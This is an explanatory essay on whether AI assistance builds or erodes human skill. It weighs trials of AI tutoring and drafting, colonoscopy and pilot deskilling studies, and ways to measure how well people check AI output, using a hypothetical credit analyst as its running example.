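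Experienced workers sometimes learn more from AI drafts than novices do. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps junior lawyers can't yet tell which parts of a draft are worth copying.

An example can also teach the wrong thing. The AI's cover letters were good by the standard the researchers were testing, and the support tool's suggestions came partly from the company's best agents. If the model leaves store leases out of every memo, the more carefully Nadia reads the memos, the more firmly she will believe that leases don't count as debt.

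## Whether the way of using AI causes the difference in learning

A popular account of why the trials conflict is that people learn when they ask AI for explanations but not when they delegate work to it. Several results fit this account. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked about concepts did better than those who handed over the coding. Liu and colleagues found that people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes's automation users lost their advantage within a week. If this account is right, Nadia's manager could tell her to work the way Paul does and expect her to learn more.

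But in all three trials people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and people who choose differently may differ in other ways.

### How selection could produce the pattern

Suppose the lender has two kinds of trainee. Strong learners score 70 on a later test without AI and weak learners score 50, whatever they do with the model. Strong learners are more curious, so they make up 80 percent of the trainees who ask for explanations and only 20 percent of those who delegate. The groups' average scores are then

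Explanation-seekers: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

Delegators: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

The gap is 12 points, even though the way of using AI makes no difference to anyone. If the manager ordered the delegators to ask for explanations, they would still average 54.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose the strong learners delegate because the work bores them, and delegating lowers anyone's score by 12 points. The delegators would then average 66 − 12 = 54, the same as the explanation-seekers, and delegation would look harmless.

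Researchers often try to solve this by comparing people who started out equally able, but this hardly helps if the test of ability is crude. Suppose the trainees in the first example begin with a one-question test that 80 percent of strong learners and 40 percent of weak learners pass. Among those who pass, the explanation-seekers still average about 68 and the delegators about 57, so the comparison removes only one point of the 12-point gap.

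*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of board games in which adults played one puzzle with an AI assistant that knew the best next move, then played similar puzzles alone. Those who had thought aloud to the assistant did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who had asked it for the solution did worse (−0.22). The only evidence of people's ability before they used the AI was their first move, their confidence in that move and how skilled they said they were. Someone who already understands the game has more thoughts to share, so the result may be weak evidence that thinking aloud teaches anything. Li and colleagues call these associations, not effects.

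Wu and colleagues report that people who had asked for help with the logic puzzles went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The help may have slowed their learning, or people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for it.

### Hints instead of answers

To rule out selection, researchers have to assign the form of help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial to do so, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on some problems, and then they took an exam with no help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

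During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some could also chat with GPT-4, and others had a tutor built on GPT-4 that gave hints but not full solutions. The researchers assigned whole classes to each kind of help, but the school had already put pupils into those classes at random.

| | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
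| Open access to GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

People usually quote these results as relative changes. Practice scores rose 48 percent with open access and 127 percent with the tutor, while exam scores fell 17 percent with open access, or about 5 points out of 100. Exam scores did not detectably fall with the tutor, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

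Pupils didn't choose their tool, so selection can't explain the lower exam scores with open access. This is good evidence that giving people an AI that will answer anything can make them learn less. It is weaker evidence that the hints protected the other group, because teachers had also supplied that group's tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that open GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?"

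Pupils with open access may have done worse because GPT-4 taught them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues found that faulty reasoning by GPT-4 on a practice problem didn't detectably lower pupils' scores on the matching exam question. They conclude that pupils were copying answers without taking them in, which seems likely. But in the same analysis, the estimated exam loss for a problem that GPT-4 always gets right is 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Current models would rarely get high-school maths wrong, so repeating the trial with one could isolate the effect of the hints much better.

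Pupils who used the tutor also learned no more than those who used their books and notes. Their practice scores more than doubled, but they did no better on the exam, though they believed they had.

A larger trial has since found weak evidence of a benefit. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee to a maths practice website with or without an AI tutor that avoids giving direct answers. They also required some pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This rule gives pupils a reason to understand the tutor's help, because they have to solve the next question themselves.

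Pupils who had both the tutor and the rule scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of question they had practised. That is about as much as pupils gained from practising the topic at all, but the result is only marginally significant, and the rule alone didn't clearly help. No group had an AI that gave answers, so the trial can't show whether hints are better than answers. It suggests that a tutor that gives hints can improve learning on a website that already has videos and worked solutions.

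### Feedback on the person's own attempt

Another way to keep people working is to have them make an attempt and let the AI comment on it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a worker who had just lost a job. Each person had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some got feedback from an AI coach on what they had written, some watched two short training videos, some got both, and some got neither.

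In the later conversations, people with the coach scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than people with no training. The gain was 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. People mostly didn't copy the coach, whose recommended phrases appeared in full in only 1.3 percent of the conversations that followed its feedback. They also needed outside feedback because they tended to overrate themselves. When asked how well they had shown understanding, 87 percent rated themselves highly, but the model that scored the conversations rated only 9 percent highly.

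These effects are large, but that model scored people on the same six behaviours the coach had just taught them. Kumar and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of conversations, and the judges tended to prefer the ones the model had scored higher. They say an independent observer would prefer a conversation with a gain as large as the coach's about two-thirds of the time, though the curve fitted to the judges' choices implies slightly under 60 percent. All the tests took place in the same session, so nobody knows how much people remembered a week later.

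More importantly for Nadia, no group had the AI write the comforting message. The trial shows that feedback on an attempt can teach people something, but it didn't test whether they would have learned as much from reading a good reply. In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, which also assigned people at random, those who only looked at an AI-written letter learned as much as those who worked on a letter with the AI. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have to do the work themselves to learn.

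Asking more of learners can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. According to Fan, novices often failed to act on the reflective prompts. Students can follow a direction without understanding the reason for it, so revising doesn't show that they learned, but those who do nothing with a prompt probably learn nothing from it.

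### Making workers think before the AI writes

Singh and colleagues report that Shell already has early-career staff frame a problem before they use AI, and that other organisations make workers commit to a judgment before they consult it. Two trials from October 2026 tested similar rules on adults doing office-style writing.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 American workers wrote two briefs with a current model, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, a random half had to answer planning questions before the model would draft anything. They said who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then chose which analyses and considerations to include. The others used an ordinary chat window.

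The planners wrote better first briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations. Nobody got the planning questions for the second brief, but the planners still did better, by 0.21 standard deviations, and gave the model clearer instructions. They had learned how to work with AI, but because everyone had the model for both briefs, the trial didn't test whether they could write a better brief alone.

Three days later, about half the participants answered a survey asking what each brief had been about. Among those who had used the ordinary chat window, 46 percent could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 65 percent of the planners. Participants weren't paid for right answers, so some may have typed "don't remember" to finish sooner. Remembering the topic requires very little learning, so the results suggest that many people who delegate a brief learn almost nothing from it.

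In the other trial, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 adults, nearly all with degrees, wrote a short essay on the four-day week from four summaries of research. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had one that would discuss the subject but wouldn't write any text until the person had stated a position and given a reason for it. Then, without AI, everyone checked eight AI-written passages about the same research, four of which contained an error.

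| | Ordinary chatbot | Had to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% |
| Time spent writing | 23 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Time spent checking passages | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% |

The difference in the last row could be chance, and so could the differences in overall accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in every group. The people who had to think first checked the passages faster, and Su and colleagues suggest this was because they had already made sense of the research while writing. But a third group, which wrote the whole essay without AI, took 21 minutes to check the passages. If doing your own thinking made checking faster, that group should have been quick too. Perhaps discussing the research with the chatbot was what helped.

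The requirement to think may not have reduced the copying either. A fourth group got the drafting feature after a similar delay, regardless of how much they had written, and copied only 25 percent of their essays. This comparison isn't very reliable, because Su and colleagues recruited that group separately and a third of its members finished before getting the drafting feature.

Neither trial measured later writing without AI. Kewenig and colleagues mention one that did, in which students who had to produce ideas before consulting a model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without the model. We would expect this result if thinking first causes learning, though the participants were again students. The closest test of making people edit is still Lira and colleagues' experiment, where being able to edit the AI's letter added nothing to what people learned.

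### What assigning a tool can prove

All these researchers assigned the form of help (*Z* in Fan's notation), but none assigned the thinking that people actually did (*A*). The second brief in Kewenig and colleagues' trial shows how much the two can differ. Although the best briefs could win a bonus, 37 percent of the people who had just gone through the planning questions pasted wording from the assignment into the chat as a prompt, compared with 44 percent of those who had never had the questions.

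Researchers can sometimes work out the effect of the thinking anyway. Suppose the lender gives a random half of its trainees a tool that only offers hints. The share who work through the memo themselves rises from 30 to 60 percent, and the average score on a later test rises by 3 points. If the tool helps only by getting people to work through the memo, then

effect of working through it = change in average score / change in share = 3 / 0.3 = 10 points

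But the hints might also contain better information about accounting, worth one point to every trainee, including those who don't think about the memo. Then only 2 of the 3 points come from the extra thinking, and its effect is 2 / 0.3, or about 7 points. The lender couldn't tell from the scores which is true, because the information and the extra thinking came together. Bastani and colleagues' study has the same problem. Pupils with the tutor more often attempted an answer or asked for help, while those with open access mostly asked for the answer. But the tutor's hints were also based on correct solutions.

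This matters for advice such as "ask the model to explain itself." It doesn't matter much to an employer who only wants to choose between two tools, since the trial shows which one leads to higher scores. To test such advice, researchers would have to give everyone the same tool and tell some, chosen at random, to ask for explanations. Fan proposes experiments of this kind and points out that the big AI companies already offer learning modes that hold back answers. Fan found no public study, up to mid-2026, of whether people learn more with these modes.

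The trials that assigned the form of help show that the kind of AI people get can change how much they learn, but not that Nadia would learn more if she started asking Paul's questions. She probably would, but the gaps in the other trials between people who sought explanations and people who delegated likely overstate how much more.

### From pupils to workers

The Turkish pupils had little choice but to use the tool they were given, because a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to stop them from opening other websites. If the lender gave Nadia a model that offered only hints, she could get the memo from another model on her phone. She would have reason to do so. In Kewenig and colleagues' trial, planning questions raised the time people spent on the first brief from 16 minutes to 28, and people who had them rated the AI as less helpful even though their briefs were better.

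Each session also ended with an exam that counted towards the pupils' grades, and they knew it would cover the topic they were practising. Nadia has no such exam, and her next memo may be about a shipping company, where little of what she learned about furniture shops applies.

A tutor that gives hints would also be harder to build for her job. Teachers wrote out the correct solution to each of the 57 practice problems, but no correct memo exists for a company that has just applied for a loan. The tutor would have to rely on the model's analysis, so its hints would repeat the model's mistakes.

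AI could be less harmful at work than at school. Gleb Tsipursky, in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026), contrasts the pupils with the customer-support agents who kept some of their gains when their AI tool broke down. He suggests that the agents learned from customers' reactions, while a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. He notes that no study has tested this explanation. If it's right, Nadia's job is closer to the pupils' situation, because she may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults.

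The lender could find out by randomly assigning half its new analysts to write down their own conclusions before opening the model, then testing all of them on unfamiliar accounts some months later. It would need about 175 analysts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so several lenders would probably have to run the trial together.

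## What happens to the skills of established experts

Nadia's manager judged companies' debts for twenty years before the lender bought the model. He already has the skill that Nadia is trying to form, so trials of people learning something new are a poor guide to what will happen to him. He risks losing that skill now that the model drafts all the memos and he only reads them.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

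The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for this risk in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job, because those are the easiest to automate.
2. That leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope.
3. People keep a skill by using it, and they mostly used it in the routine work.
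4. The machine fails in unusual situations, so the cases people still handle are the hardest ones.

Experts who take over only the cases AI can't handle need more skill than before but get less practice. A better model can make this worse, because they have to take over less often. Suppose the model handles 98 of every 100 loan applications well. The loan manager gets the other two, such as one from a company that has moved its debts to a sister firm. He learned to spot such transfers by working through hundreds of ordinary accounts, which he no longer does.

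How much this matters depends on how fast unused skills fade. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that people lose cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy faster than physical ones. Judging credit is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so the manager's skill is likely to fade faster than a physical skill would. But retention also depends on how well someone learned the skill, and he has had twenty years to learn it. He also still uses it to some extent when he reads the memos.

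### Colonoscopies without AI

The most discussed evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI tools can now analyse the video during the procedure and mark possible growths.

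*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without it in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

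The mix of patients may have changed, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the tool arrived. But two age groups adjust only crudely for age, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

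The results on days when the tool was on give another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent from before they had any AI, though this difference could be chance. If the tool helps at all, the simplest explanation is that there were fewer adenomas to find. The alternative is that the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the tool made up only half of the loss.

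In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised the concern that doctors who do nearly twice as many colonoscopies may be tired or rushed. This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because the extra colonoscopies replaced screening ones that the study didn't count. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

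The fall in detection rates was also uneven across centres. It was 12 and 8 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates, but only about 4 points and 1 point at the other two, by the paper's figures. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting rates may partly have been luck, in which case they would have dropped anyway. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If both groups had kept their old rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. The women would have found about two-thirds of these, so the headline result depends heavily on a few doctors.

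### Loss of skill or loss of effort?

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues have a similar view. They think the doctors may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior." Budzyń and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopies when an AI tool was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the tool's marks may keep waiting when working without it.

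Researchers could test whether the doctors had lost skill or were just searching less carefully by showing them recorded colonoscopies and paying them for every adenoma they found. If the doctors still missed more than before, less careful searching would be a poor explanation.

The journal published several letters about the study. In a reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

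### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre in Japan, where half of the procedure rooms had an AI tool.

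| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| When they worked without AI | On days when the tool was off | After the tool was gone | In rooms without the tool |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any growth of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Finds without AI, before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% → 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% → 36.3% | No decline |

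Neither Norwegian change was clearly different from zero. The data on the experienced doctors are precise enough to make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A short dip would be hard to see in the Norwegian data, because a doctor who missed growths in the first twenty colonoscopies and then recovered would have a nearly normal average. But this can't explain the result from Japan, where doctors also alternated between working with and without AI.

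Another possibility is that the Polish doctors mostly missed small growths, which the Norwegian trial didn't count. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and after the tool arrived (0.062 and 0.063). Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool enough to become dependent on it. They found no more growths with it than without it, and some doctors in the trial disliked its sound alerts.

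The Japanese researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that their team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also reports that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study didn't include any. In the Japanese study, the doctors who started with high detection rates got better even without AI, but they may have learned this from the tool or just from three more years of work. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers write that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

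Together, these studies make it plausible that experts search less carefully while they have regular access to AI, but give little reason to think that experts forget how to search within a few months. None of the studies followed people who had used AI in nearly every case for ten years, which is the situation Bainbridge's argument is about.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for much longer than doctors have. Gan and Gan describe several studies of how pilots perform without it. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the plane is. Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern for skills in general.

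It also gives another reason why experts may not notice what they have lost. A pilot who finds that he can still steer the plane may conclude that his flying skills are intact. Nadia's manager could make the same mistake if he wrote a memo himself and the sentences still came easily. His ability to notice what is missing from a set of accounts may have faded more than his writing, and he might not discover this from an afternoon spent on an ordinary company's accounts.

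Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach (lining the aircraft up for landing) flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. If this holds for credit, the manager's recent practice will matter more than his twenty years of experience.

The study doesn't prove that practice was the cause, because pilots who fly by hand more often may already have been better at it. Still, long experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice in these pilots. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that recent flying was related to manual handling in simulator tests.

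### Accountants and writers

The evidence about office work is much thinner. The closest case to the manager's comes from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* After a group of accountants lost an automated accounting system they had used for more than a decade, the researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

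That looks like real skill decay among experienced office workers. But the system didn't use AI, and the accountants had more than ten years to lose their skills, while nobody has used ChatGPT for much more than four.

Researchers studying generative AI have mostly asked people about their skills instead of testing those skills. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people who write for a living. Those who saw AI as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills, but also less satisfaction and more strain. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, along with habits that Varanasi and colleagues associate with long-term loss of skill. Those who saw it as both reported high productivity and a lot of effort to maintain their skills.

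The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's skill got worse or whether treating AI as a rival helps writers stay sharp. Writers who care most about their craft may be more likely both to practise and to resent the competition. Varanasi and colleagues asked about skill maintenance partly because people may not know how much of a skill they have lost. That is a sensible reason, but writers may be getting worse even if they say they practise a lot, or may not yet have lost any skill despite practising little.

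For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 percent, and people became less confident that they could prove their answers to the harder problems were right.

This is very weak evidence that using AI made them worse at checking. Each round had only 21 to 36 participants, not all of them the same people, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and had no comparison group. The problems were also mathematical, with answers that can be proved right or wrong, unlike most of what a credit memo contains.

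Self-reported confidence can differ from actual skill, and in this study a drop in confidence may even mean that people were becoming more realistic. On the hardest problem, only 48 percent of answers were right, but the share of people who believed they were right was about 35 percentage points higher. Worry about losing skills is also different from measured loss. In a survey that Lenharo reports, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians in the US worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. They may be right to worry, but the survey doesn't show whether they have lost any skill.

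A better study would give experienced writers or analysts the same kind of unaided task every few months and record how much they used AI in between. It could start before an employer introduced the tool and include colleagues in an office that got it a year later. This would cost more than a questionnaire, but it would measure any loss of skill directly.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require experts to keep practising. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules for two jobs. The operator of a nuclear reactor has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short has to do 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every year, operators also have to pass an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings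 within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly.

These rules are very useful because anyone can check whether a person has met them. They are also stricter than anything a typical office worker faces. But shifts and landings are only a rough guide to skill. A reactor operator could spend all seven shifts watching a plant that runs perfectly, and Bainbridge thought that kind of work would not keep people ready for an emergency. The emergency drills and the yearly test deal with this problem better than the shifts do, although the test can't show how much an operator has forgotten in the months since taking it.

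The rule for pilots counts takeoffs and landings, but Casner and colleagues found the bigger losses in the thinking that manual flight requires. A pilot could satisfy the rule and still leave the navigation to the computer on every flight.

In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and in normal service. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to make sure pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was not in a good position to find out how often they did it.

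The lender could test the manager on past borrowers whose later fate it knows, hiding their names and seeing whether he spots the ones that got into trouble. That would give him practice and measure his skill, though he would need a fair number of cases before his score was reliable. It would work better than copying the pilots' rule and making him write three memos a quarter without the model, because he could comply with that by choosing three easy companies.

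### Skills that experts can let go

All of this takes time, which some skills aren't worth. Few people now regret that accountants are slow at long division. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to, because surgeons can now fix many of those complications without open surgery.

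Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy in a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study. If a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus less on scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this skill reallocation. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing, impaired or wrong. They recommend tracking doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it off.

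Whether the trade is a good one depends partly on how much the tool adds. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit, because using AI at other times may have weakened the doctors who worked without it in those trials. A large study of American veterans' hospitals avoids this problem by comparing hospitals that got an AI tool with hospitals that didn't, where the tool can't have weakened the doctors. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 hospitals with the tool and slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it.

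Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 percent of patients before AI. With the tool she finds them in 32 percent, but her rate without it falls to 22 percent, as in Poland. If the tool is available for a share *a* of her patients, she does better overall than before when

32*a* + 22(1 − *a*) > 28

which means when *a* is more than 0.6. A tool that works on 95 percent of days would give her an average of 31.5 percent, so her patients would be better off even though she had become much worse without it. But if she reaches only 25 percent with the tool, which is about what the Polish doctors managed, her patients are worse off however often it works.

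This calculation treats all growths alike, but the tool may be better at finding some than others. In the veterans' hospitals, it didn't clearly improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot and can also lead to cancer. A doctor has to find many of those herself even when the tool is working perfectly. If she has got out of the habit of searching, she'll miss them without knowing it.

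The change in Chehade's example also took a long time to become safe. Surgeons could give up open surgery once the complications of the new methods could be treated without it, but until then some patients still needed a surgeon who could perform it. Nadia's manager can safely forget how to lay out a memo or work out an interest ratio by hand, since a spreadsheet can calculate the ratio whether or not the model is running. But if he forgets when a store lease counts as debt, he'll approve the memo that leaves the leases out.

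## The skill needed to check AI output

A memo can be wrong because of something it leaves out. To catch the missing store leases, a reader has to know three things the memo doesn't mention: that furniture chains often rent their shops, that these leases can count as debt, and where to find them in a company's accounts.

To check AI output, according to *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025), programmers have to recognise typical AI failures, such as made-up facts and faulty assumptions. They also have to compare the output with what they know about software and the business, and run the code to see whether it works. Nadia can learn the model's typical mistakes just by using it. But she can't test a credit memo the way a programmer tests code, because she has to wait to see whether the borrower repays. She therefore has to rely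 more on her own knowledge of credit. Her manager got that knowledge by writing memos for twenty years, and it isn't obvious that Nadia can get it by reviewing the model's memos.

### Can people learn to check by checking?

The best argument for learning by reviewing is that it's fast. If a memo takes a day to write and an hour to review, Nadia can study eight companies in the time it would take her to write about one. She'll see more industries and more kinds of mistake.

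*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, supports a version of this view. It describes a path on which developers' judgment grows along with the AI's skill, because they keep turning what they learn into standards for the AI to follow. It also warns that AI's skill can grow faster than its ability to judge its own work reliably, which leaves developers to do the judging. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts of their experience, so it can't show whether their judgment improved.

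Research on earlier tools also gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. But these results may not carry over to language models, which can also do the reasoning.

The counterargument is that a finished memo doesn't show the decisions that went into it. An analyst who works out a company's debt herself has to read the notes to the accounts, where she'll probably find the leases. A reviewer starts from the total, which looks complete even if it omits the leases. The results of Shen and Tamkin's trial fit this argument, since the programmers who had used AI trailed the others most on debugging questions.

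Reviewers also get poor feedback. Suppose Nadia reviews 200 memos a year, 5 percent contain a serious error, and she catches 60 percent of those. She finds six errors and misses four, and she may never hear about the four, which are the ones she most needs to learn from. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2 percent of memos, she'll catch two or three a year and mostly practice agreeing with the model.

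Teachers can get around this by planting errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with an AI assistant whose code contained deliberate bugs. Many said they had learned about debugging and understood the code better, though these are only their own impressions. The students also had to recover from the failures they found, so they did some of the programming as well as reviewing code.

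Programmers who use AI at work don't necessarily get more practice at reviewing. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate 26 activities and experiences when programming with AI and without it. They reported that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, reviewed fewer pull requests, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much with AI as without it, and this may be the most useful practice.

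To find out whether people must do the work to learn to check it, researchers would have to train one group by having them review AI output and another by having them do the work, then test how many errors each group finds. Su and colleagues' trial did part of this, and people who had written their essay without AI checked passages about as accurately as chatbot users. This is slight evidence against the idea that checking depends on doing, but one essay is very little practice. Wu and colleagues measured how well people solved logic puzzles after getting AI help, not how well they found mistakes in someone else's solution. The colonoscopy studies did measure detection, but the doctors were looking for growths, not an AI's errors.

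Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence they reviewed isolates the effect of a change in practice on how well people later detect errors by themselves. They also argue that people can keep the ability to check without still doing every task they learned it from. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

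So Nadia probably doesn't need to write every memo herself. She might learn a lot from reviewing if she had to commit to a verdict on each memo and then found out whether she was right. She does neither when she clicks "approve" on 200 memos a year.

### Measuring how well someone checks

The manager can't tell who is best at checking by counting the errors each analyst catches, because an analyst who rejects every memo will catch them all. He needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty memos that the analyst flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good memos that the analyst flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two in a sensitivity index:

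*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and −1.645 for 5 percent.

The idea is that every memo makes the analyst suspicious to some degree, and she flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty memos arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but some sound memos arouse more than some faulty ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind, *d′* is the distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations. Someone who is guessing has a *d′* of 0. A warier analyst has a lower threshold, which raises both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate but leaves *d′* unchanged.

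Suppose Nadia flags 80 percent of faulty memos and 20 percent of good ones, while Paul flags 60 percent of faulty memos and 5 percent of good ones. Nadia catches more errors, but Paul has the higher *d′*, at 0.25 + 1.645 = 1.90 compared with her 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. He is better at telling faulty memos from good ones, and he would catch more errors than Nadia if he flagged memos as readily as she does.

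Gan and Gan use the index to separate what people can do from what an automated checker adds. In their example, reviewers working alone detect 50.0 percent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

*d′* = *z*(50.0%) − *z*(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

With the automated checker, they detect 91.1 percent and still raise 5 percent false alarms:

*d′* = *z*(91.1%) − *z*(5%) = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993

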